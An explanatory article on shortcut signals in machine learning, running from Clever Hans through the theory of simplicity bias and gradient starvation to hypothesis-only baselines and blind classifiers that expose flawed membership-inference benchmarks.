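# Finding and removing shortcut signals in learned models

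## What a shortcut signal is

In machine learning, a shortcut signal, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in the model's intended use. The label is the answer the model should give for each example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A feature is anything in the input that the model could use to work out that answer. A model that depends on a shortcut can score very well during development and then fail in use. The core signal is the information the model should rely on, because it bears on the intended question and still predicts the label in use. It is often subtler than the shortcut. Psychologists found the same problem in animals long before anyone trained a neural network, and a horse is their standard example.

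### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin who spent four years teaching him arithmetic, reading and the calendar. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. In September 1904 thirteen observers, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, signed a statement saying they could find no cue passing from the questioner to the horse. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst began removing possible sources of cues instead of looking for the cues themselves.

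Pfungst's full account, *Clever Hans* (1907), describes how he tested whether the horse Hans relied on the questioner's knowledge. He first showed Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see, and the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials, so the answer evidently came from the people. Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

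Removing a cue only partly can make it look irrelevant. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had looked around the edge, and the horse answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which would have led him to conclude that the horse needed no visual sign.

The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners bent forward very slightly after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when it reached the expected number. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Without the cue, Hans showed no ability to do arithmetic.

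### A definition, and what it depends on

A formal version comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and compare the data a model trains on with the data it will meet in deployment. Written out as probabilities of the label $y$, their two conditions are:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

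$$P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

Once the core part of an input is known, the spurious part still helps predict the label in training but not in deployment. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on the spurious part.

The first condition is arguably too strict. If the core part fully determines the label, as an animal's shape might determine whether a photograph shows a cow, no other feature can add to it. Grass in the background would then not count as spurious, even if a model used nothing else. The looser wording, a feature that predicts the label in the data but not in use, covers this case but is somewhat less precise.

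Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, include the model in the definition. They compare two features using pairs of examples that differ on one feature and agree on the other. For each set of pairs, they compute a score $S$, which is how often the model gives both members the same output minus how often the two have the same true label. Suppose the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the digits are red or green. A model that uses only color gives different outputs for pairs that differ in color but belong to the same class, so $S_{\text{color}} = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same output for pairs that share a color but belong to different classes, so $S_{\text{digit}} = 1 - 0 = 1$. The feature with the lower score is the shortcut relative to the other, and the shortcut bias is half the difference between the scores,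 which here is the maximum of 1. For a model that used only the digit, both scores and the bias would be 0, so color would not be a shortcut by this measure. The conditions of Tanaka and colleagues, by contrast, depend only on the data.

Because the formal definition includes the deployment data, the same feature can be a shortcut for one purpose and a sound predictor for another. A model that assigns billing codes after discharge can fairly use an antibiotic order in a hospital record, since the order is there by then and bears on what the hospital will charge for. The order is useless for a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before doctors suspect it. Doctors order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the order doesn't exist yet when a warning would help.

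Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a published study that used an illegitimate feature, anti-hypertensive drugs, to predict hypertension. They do not divide such features into subtypes because, they argue, whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem, and judging it requires knowledge of the field. The same is true of images. In a widely used test dataset, landbirds mostly appear against land and waterbirds against water, and researchers treat the background as the shortcut. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the legitimate feature and the bird's own features would be spurious.

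The complaint that a feature does not generalize is incomplete until someone specifies what data it should generalize to. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe that researchers rarely specify this, and that no correlation would hold in every conceivable dataset.

### Shortcut, spurious correlation, confounder and leakage

Four terms with overlapping meanings are used for this problem, and one case shows how they differ. Researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, and the model learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

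Strictly speaking, the token is the shortcut. Its association with pneumonia is a spurious correlation, which is a relation between two variables, not a feature. The hospital is a confounder, a third variable that affects both how the token looks and what share of patients have pneumonia. Leakage, in the narrow sense, is information in the input that would not be available when the prediction is needed. The token is not leakage, because it is already on the film when the doctor wants an answer. The antibiotic order in an early-warning model is both leakage and a shortcut.

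Authors do not consistently follow this usage. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the pneumonia model as a shortcut, but uses the word for the decision rule. In its terms, the token would be a "shortcut feature". Bell and Wang treat the case as a spurious correlation. Kapoor and Narayanan list it as leakage, because data from one hospital cannot support a claim about patients in another. They define leakage broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Using that definition, they found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives an older definition, based on information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

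Some leakage involves no shortcut. If the same record is in both the training and test sets, a model can label it correctly from memory, without using a marker that stands for the label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, discusses duplicates under leakage and treats shortcuts separately, as artifacts of the dataset.

"Spurious correlation" is the loosest of the four terms. In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. For example, the range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang note that one could predict the other quite well. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, though it is stable enough that it need not be a shortcut. Machine-learning papers seldom use the term in this sense.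 Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang classified, 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Papers much more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). Smaller numbers did so because it is harmful or because a human would not use it.

The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats shortcuts as the spurious correlations that models learn. Steinmann and colleagues share this view but differ on which correlations are spurious. Ye and colleagues' formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a marker can accompany the label every time and still be spurious. The objection seems right, since training does the least to discourage a model from relying on a perfect marker.

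They also warn that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature. In their causal reading of the bird pictures, the bird's own characteristics determine both where it lives and what it is called. The confounder is therefore the core signal, and a practitioner who removed it would delete the signal the model should use.

### Why an ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut

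Developers usually shuffle their data, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This held-out test catches overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur. It cannot catch a shortcut, because shuffling spreads the shortcut evenly over both parts.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and the moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work well on held-out pictures of the same kind, so a high score there does not show which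 rule the network learned. Collecting more pictures in the same way would not help either.

A held-out score can also favor the model that does worse when the data change. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimization algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values without changing their order doesn't affect which algorithm does better. It does change many of the features used for the prediction. On ordinary test problems, a model with all the features reached an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change reached 0.45. On stretched problems, the restricted model stayed at 0.45 and the full model dropped to 0.23.

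Exposing a shortcut requires a shifted test, in which the shortcut no longer goes with the label. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes one for robots that follow verbal instructions. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test pairs each instruction with the other task's cue and measures the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. This distinguishes a robot that follows the cue from one that attempts the right task but fails, whereas a plain failure rate counts both as failures. Pfungst used the same logic when he got the horse Clever Hans to tap 20 times in answer to a request for 13.

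### Measures and questions

An attribution is a score for each part of an input that indicates how much that part contributed to a prediction. Over an image, these scores form a heat map, which is how researchers noticed a classifier relying on a copyright tag in photographs of horses. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some piece of information, but not that the model uses it. Ablation means removing a feature from the data or the activations to see what changes, as with the blinders.

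AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across classes, with each class weighted equally. The equal weighting matters when one class is rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy has 95% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.49, because its F1 for the sick is zero.

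Someone who suspects a shortcut has four questions to answer, and answering one does not settle the next. The first is whether the data contain a shortcut, and the second is whether the model uses it. A model does not always use a shortcut in its data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings and found shortcut learning in only four of the cases. The third question is what happens without the shortcut. The answer depends on whether one deletes it only from the inputs of a finished model, as Pfungst did with Hans, or also from the training data before fitting a new one. The fourth is what the model uses instead. Hans had no other way to answer, but a model with thousands of other features available may turn to the core signal or to a second shortcut, and a good score on ordinary test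 data does not show which.

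## Why training favours easy markers

A training set usually contains several features that predict the label. A network often relies on a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract. Researchers call part of this tendency simplicity bias, meaning that networks fit their data with simple functions where they can. For example, recognizing a background color takes a simpler function than recognizing the shape of a bird. The bias is useful when the simple rule is also the right one.

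### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties of a feature in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The two are hard to vary independently in photographs, so the researchers built artificial data in which they could set each one separately.

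Every example starts as two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core signal. Each number follows a bell curve centered on a positive value for one class and on the matching negative value for the other, so its sign serves as a guess at the label. The feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which that guess is right. Hermann and colleagues kept it at 0.9 for the core signal and never set it higher for the shortcut. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor $\alpha$, placed it along its own random direction $w$ in a space of 100 dimensions, and added the results:

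$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The network receives only $x$. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

A classifier can have good reason to make some use of the shortcut in these data, because $z_s$ may add information that $z_c$ lacks. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. Both label a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. Reliance is 1 if the labels follow the sign of $z_s$ alone, −1 if they follow $z_c$ alone, and 0 if they follow both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

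When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This was true both for ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and for units using the S-shaped tanh function.

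In a theoretical analysis of wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of its class centers from zero. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. In this approximation, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core signal with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is about 24% greater.

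In images, an object's size can act as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. If the circle was large enough, the network relied on its color even when the square's color predicted the label better. The researchers found the same effect in the pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. On test images where the bird and the background indicated different labels, networks classified the bird more accurately if the training images had larger birds, missing patches of background or gray backgrounds. Networks use the background as a shortcut partly because it is large and colorful.

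### Speed of learning and final weight

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzes the same preference with the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a small training step that changes the network's output on one example also changes the output on the other. In very wide networks the table stays almost constant during training, so one can calculate how training will proceed.

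The table splits into directions, each of which is a pattern of outputs across the whole training set. One pattern might be high for every picture with water in it and low for the rest. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of a direction measures how strongly training moves the outputs along it. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, the error along direction $i$ after time $t$ is

$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0)$$

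Suppose the shortcut's direction has an eigenvalue of 10 and the core signal's has an eigenvalue of 1. At $\eta t = 0.3$, 5% of the shortcut's error remains ($e^{-3}$), compared with 74% of the core signal's ($e^{-0.3}$). The core signal needs ten times as long to reach 5%, so a developer who stops training early gets a model that has learned mostly the shortcut.

To find out which features get large eigenvalues, Lim and colleagues studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, has its center at $\mu_k$, and has a variance $\sigma_k^2$ around that center. If the centers lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for cluster $k$ is

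$$\lambda_k = \sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

It grows with the number of examples in the cluster and with the strength of the signal they share. A shortcut that accompanies the label in 95% of examples has a large advantage because so many examples share it. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image contributed to each direction in a small nonlinear network. In celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair, the directions with large eigenvalues depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair.

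In a related result, Li and colleagues found that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in the raw data. In their red and green digits, colour accounted for 25.4% of the pixel variance and the digit class for 16.6%. The gap between colour and shape is probably much wider, because the class's share includes variance due to colour. Colour matched the class in 90% of the images, so the average images of the two classes differ by 0.8 times the colour difference (0.9 minus 0.1). With classes of equal size, colour alone would give the digit class a share of about 16.3% ($0.8^2 \times 25.4$), which leaves very little for shape.

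A feature that a network learns first need not be the one it relies on most in the end, since the error along every direction eventually shrinks toward zero. Lim and colleagues therefore also derived the weight of each direction once a linear network has converged:

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Suppose that the shortcut separates the classes in 95% of examples and only the core signal does so in the other 5%, with centers at distance 1 from zero. The outcome depends on how widely the examples scatter around their centers:

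| Variance $\sum\pi\sigma^2$ | Shortcut eigenvalue | Core eigenvalue | Shortcut final weight | Core final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the core signal 16 times more slowly than the shortcut but ends up giving the two nearly equal weight. When the clusters are wide, it learns both at fairly similar speeds but ends up giving the shortcut ten times as much weight as the core signal. Spread in the data acts like a penalty on all the weights, and it shrinks a weight most when few examples support it. Longer training can therefore help when the clusters are tight, but not when they are wide. Lim and colleagues point out that real images scatter widely within each group, so wide clusters are probably more common.

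### The disagreement over linear models

Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias toward available features, while Lim and colleagues derive shortcut learning in the same kind of network. Both results can be right because they use different data and different notions of bias.

The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes that examples hardly scatter around their class centers. Lim and colleagues call this assumption risky. It matters because, in their formula, both weights in the example above approach 1 as the variance approaches zero, whatever share of the examples each direction has. The imbalance therefore disappears from the final weights.

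The studies also measure reliance on the shortcut differently. Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance that exceeds the best classifier's. The best boundary for their bell-shaped data is a straight line, and a linear model trained on squared error will settle close to that line however much one amplifies the shortcut, so it can hardly score as biased. Lim and colleagues look at the weight the model gives the shortcut. The best linear fit to their training set relies on the shortcut because most of the examples support it.

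Total reliance on a marker is the more useful measure for someone worried about shortcuts, because a model that uses an antibiotic order exactly as much as the training records warrant will still fail when the order is missing. Choosing a linear model therefore does not prevent this failure.

### Gradient starvation

Both kernel analyses use squared error, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, also called log-loss. Cross-entropy creates a further obstacle to learning the core signal. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named it gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, they altered photographs of cats and dogs so that light intensity indicated the class. The network did not learn whiskers or body shape, although both were still in the pictures.

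For an example with label $y$ (1 or −1) and network output $f$, the margin $m = yf$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut alone has brought an example to a margin of 5, the example has about one seventy-fifth of the pull it had at a margin of 0, so it does little to make the network learn anything else.

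*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can drive its training loss to zero by learning to read the arrows. The positions still contain everything it would need to learn chess, but once the loss is zero, training no longer pushes it to do so. In the paper's formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in wide networks when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples.

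The researchers tested the idea by adding a penalty on the square of the network's output, which keeps margins small and so preserves each example's influence on training. They again used the task of classifying colored digits. Color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and the penalized one reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on gray images. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned their settings on the test data.

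The penalized network still used color. On colored images with no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, far below guessing, so both had learned the misleading color rule. The penalized network had also learned shape, and its predictions from color were less confident, so it usually followed shape when the two disagreed.

### Margins, and why they are not the whole cause

A model can keep relying on a shortcut after long training, even when a perfect predictor is available, so slow learning is not the only problem. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their inputs have 300 coordinates. One always equals the label, another is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and the rest are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with log-loss and tested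 it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy was still below 50%.

When a linear model trained with log-loss can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent moves it toward the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This preference for small weights favours the shortcut. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the core signal, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core signal. The model gets the training examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class right by memorising their noise, which is useless on new data.

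Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with the same margin on every training example would use only the core signal in this task. They designed losses that push margins toward a common value, including a version of the output penalty from the starvation work. On the bird photographs, these losses raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where a model does worst) from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Margins evidently matter, but much of the problem remained.

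One reason, according to Lim and colleagues, is that the core coordinate in Puli and colleagues' task equals the label exactly, with no spread. Lim and colleagues show that on their own clustered data, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution as the output penalty grows. That solution has the unequal weights in the table above, so the shortcut can dominate even when training no longer enlarges margins.

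Their experiments on photographs are weaker evidence than the derivation. They trained ResNet-18 with log-loss, squared error and the output penalty, and compared its test predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels". Under all three losses, the predictions matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels, at about 0.83 versus 0.82 on the birds and 0.953 versus 0.951 on the celebrities. Those gaps are tiny, and the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions.

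A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025), also suggests a bias towards simplicity that margins do not explain. The experiment gave networks two useful coordinates. A single threshold on the first separated the classes, while the second required dividing its range into three bands. The networks relied on the first even when it gave the smaller margin.

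### Changing the activation function

If availability depends on the network as well as the data, changing the network should change which feature it learns. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by replacing ReLU, the usual activation function (the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input). They defined the new curve by about 50 adjustable points and searched for useful shapes in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a fresh network with the curve held fixed, and the outer loop adjusted the curve to improve that network's accuracy on validation images.

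The images were collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. A network with ReLU activations relied on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for two other activation functions, one using validation images in which only the digit was informative and the other using images in which only the photograph was. Each function made the trained network rely more on the part of the collage that was informative in its validation images, although the training images were the same.

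This is good evidence that gradient descent does not inevitably produce a preference for easy features. It is less useful as a remedy, because someone has to know which half is the shortcut to build the validation images, and with enough further training the networks again relied mainly on the simple features.

Training settings also affect shortcut bias. Li and colleagues found that, on colored digits, smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced the bias, while adding random noise to the pixels increased it. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the core signal, an assumption that may not hold in larger models.

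### What to suspect first

The first marker to check is one that appears with the label in most examples and that a model can detect with a very simple rule, even if it isn't the best predictor in the data. In images, the obvious candidates are backgrounds, overall color and brightness. In hospital records, a model can use a yes-or-no column for a test or drug order with a single threshold, but it needs a more complicated function to detect a slow decline across several measurements. Columns with a large numerical range are also worth checking if nobody has rescaled them, because their scale amplifies their signal in a gradient-trained network.

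Size is only a rough guide to how easily a network picks up a marker. Lim and colleagues found that a patch in the corner of a digit image became more available as they enlarged it from 1 to 49 pixels, but a small mark that always looks the same can still be easy to pick up. The most common label can also act as a shortcut, and the first rule a network learns may not be the one it finally uses. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the photographs, the network first called every bird a landbird, the majority class, and its predictions came to follow the background only later.

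Earlier training can change which features a model relies on. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in pictures where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs light. The model relied on the animals' shade when it started from random weights. It relied more on their other features when it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many cats and dogs.

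## Testing for a shortcut with trivial baselines

The easiest test for a shortcut needs only the data. A developer trains a predictor on inputs that leave out something the intended task requires, then measures its score. A good score means that something else in the data predicts the labels.

### The procedure

The developer starts by choosing a deliberately inadequate input, such as half of a question, the date of a record, or the words of a text without their order. The narrowest input is the suspected marker alone, and a model trained on it is called a shortcut-only model. Researchers used one in a study of tribunal decisions. A broader input, such as all the words in a text, can also reveal markers that nobody suspected. A simple predictor helps because the developer can look up which words or columns carry the most weight.

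The next step is cross-validation, which keeps the predictor from scoring well by memorizing the examples. The developer divides the examples into, say, five parts, fits the predictor on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested. Related examples should stay in the same part. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a word classifier to separate excerpts of older books from excerpts of books first published in 2023 or later. Its AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test parts. Part of the first score evidently came from recognizing authors and their characters.

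Finally, the developer compares the result with guessing and with the serious model's score on the same examples. The gap between the two scores can mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a comparison of AI judges with simple predictors, splits the gap into gains and losses:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{acc}_{\text{baseline}} = P(\text{only the model is right}) - P(\text{only the baseline is right})$$

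Suppose the model scores 80% and the baseline 70%. The model may be right wherever the baseline is, and on another 10% of examples. Or the model alone may be right on 25% of examples and the baseline alone on 15%, in which case the two probably work in quite different ways.

A high baseline score is stronger evidence of a shortcut the more certain it is that the baseline cannot do the task. The clearest case is a task that is impossible without an input the baseline doesn't receive.

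### Was the text in the training data?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. This matters in copyright disputes, in privacy audits, and when someone suspects that a model trained on the questions used to test it. Researchers call the methods attacks, and most of them use the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next word. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an attack guesses that a text with an unusually low loss is a member, or part of the training data.

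Testing a membership inference attack requires texts known to be in the model's training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers often assembled both sets after a model's release. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The labels are right for a model trained between those dates, but the two sets differ in age as well as membership.

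Das and colleagues tested such benchmarks with "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query the language model. If members and non-members were otherwise alike, a blind classifier could only guess. The simplest one extracts all the dates in a text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a cutoff. This works because a text can mention any earlier year but rarely gives a specific date in the future. On WikiMIA, this date rule found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same error rate, the best published attack found 43.2%, despite having access to the model.

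A bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%. It counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and learns how strongly each word indicates membership, so it can use references to events, products and fashions as well as dates. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and the deadline for the ICCV computer vision conference was March 8.

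Matching publication dates did not always remove the shortcut. One benchmark used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and restricted both members and non-members to books published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the library later, after it had changed the standard text at the front of its books, for example by changing the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove such text. Their word classifier's AUROC fell from nearly perfect to 0.889. It now relied on old spellings such as "mediæval" and on racial slurs, which were less common in the later additions.

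Blind classifiers outperformed the best published attack on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. The table shows the share of members found on five of them.

| Benchmark | Non-members wrongly flagged | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier months vs. one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
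| Research papers, two adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The book and paper comparisons are approximate because Das and colleagues had to rebuild those datasets, which were not public. The WikiMIA gap is far too large for such details to matter.

Some later benchmarks have the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a blind classifier reached an AUROC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, while the best attack reached 0.998. On a set of Flickr photographs, the blind classifier scored 0.991 and the best attack 0.942. The flaw is less severe in WikiMIA-hard, where the blind classifier scored 0.577 and the best attack 0.640.

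### What was left of the attacks

A high blind score shows that a benchmark is flawed, but an attack might still work on a sound benchmark. Researchers have since tested the attacks on members and non-members from the same period.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reproduced the blind result on WikiMIA, where a bag-of-words classifier with five-fold cross-validation had an AUROC of 0.970 and attacks based on the model's word probabilities reached at most 0.69. It then tested on MIMIR, a random split that takes members from the training part of the Pile, a public text collection, and non-members from the Pile's official test part. On MIMIR, the date rule had an AUROC of 0.556 and the word classifier 0.646.

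The date result is close to guessing, as it should be. The word result is higher than a random split should allow, probably because a cleaning step introduced a new shortcut. MIMIR's filter removes non-members that share too many long phrases with the training data. This leaves unusual texts among the non-members, while the members are not filtered this way. Meeus and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on texts taken directly from the Pile. After MIMIR's milder filter, the score was still near 0.5 for six kinds of text but 0.68 for computer code from GitHub. A stricter filter raised it to as much as 0.86.

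Meeus and colleagues left out the GitHub code and ran the published attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54. Five of the attacks were recent, and their inventors had reported improvements over earlier methods.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided filtering after the fact by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. Texts the model had already trained on were the members, and texts still waiting in the shuffled queue were the non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5.

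The newest results are somewhat better for the attacks. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies, and on date and text quality where they could, until a blind word classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50. The best attack that needed no labeled examples averaged 0.68. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far a standard compression program can shrink that text. It scored 0.59 on texts from the main training stage and 0.78 on texts from a later one, largely because curated math problems were much easier to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two sets, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42. A difference that large could account for most of what the early papers reported as evidence of memorization.

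Language models do memorize some of their training data. Maricato took 500 training documents containing an email address or telephone number and gave a Pythia model the text just before it. For 83 of them, at least one of 32 continuations contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it after an unrelated passage. A blind classifier cannot recover text in this way. Wang and colleagues note that attacks that use more compute, by training many reference models for comparison, can succeed. A small number of documents can be badly exposed even when the average is near 0.5.

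### Half of a sentence pair

Researchers ran a similar test in 2018 on natural language inference. In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A hypothesis-only baseline gets no premise.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets. On six of them, it beat always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On another dataset, it beat the best published system, which used both the premise and the hypothesis.

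The cues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a caption and wrote one sentence for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often produced a contradiction by adding "no" or "nobody", or by writing that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" indicated a contradiction too, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of an entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors.

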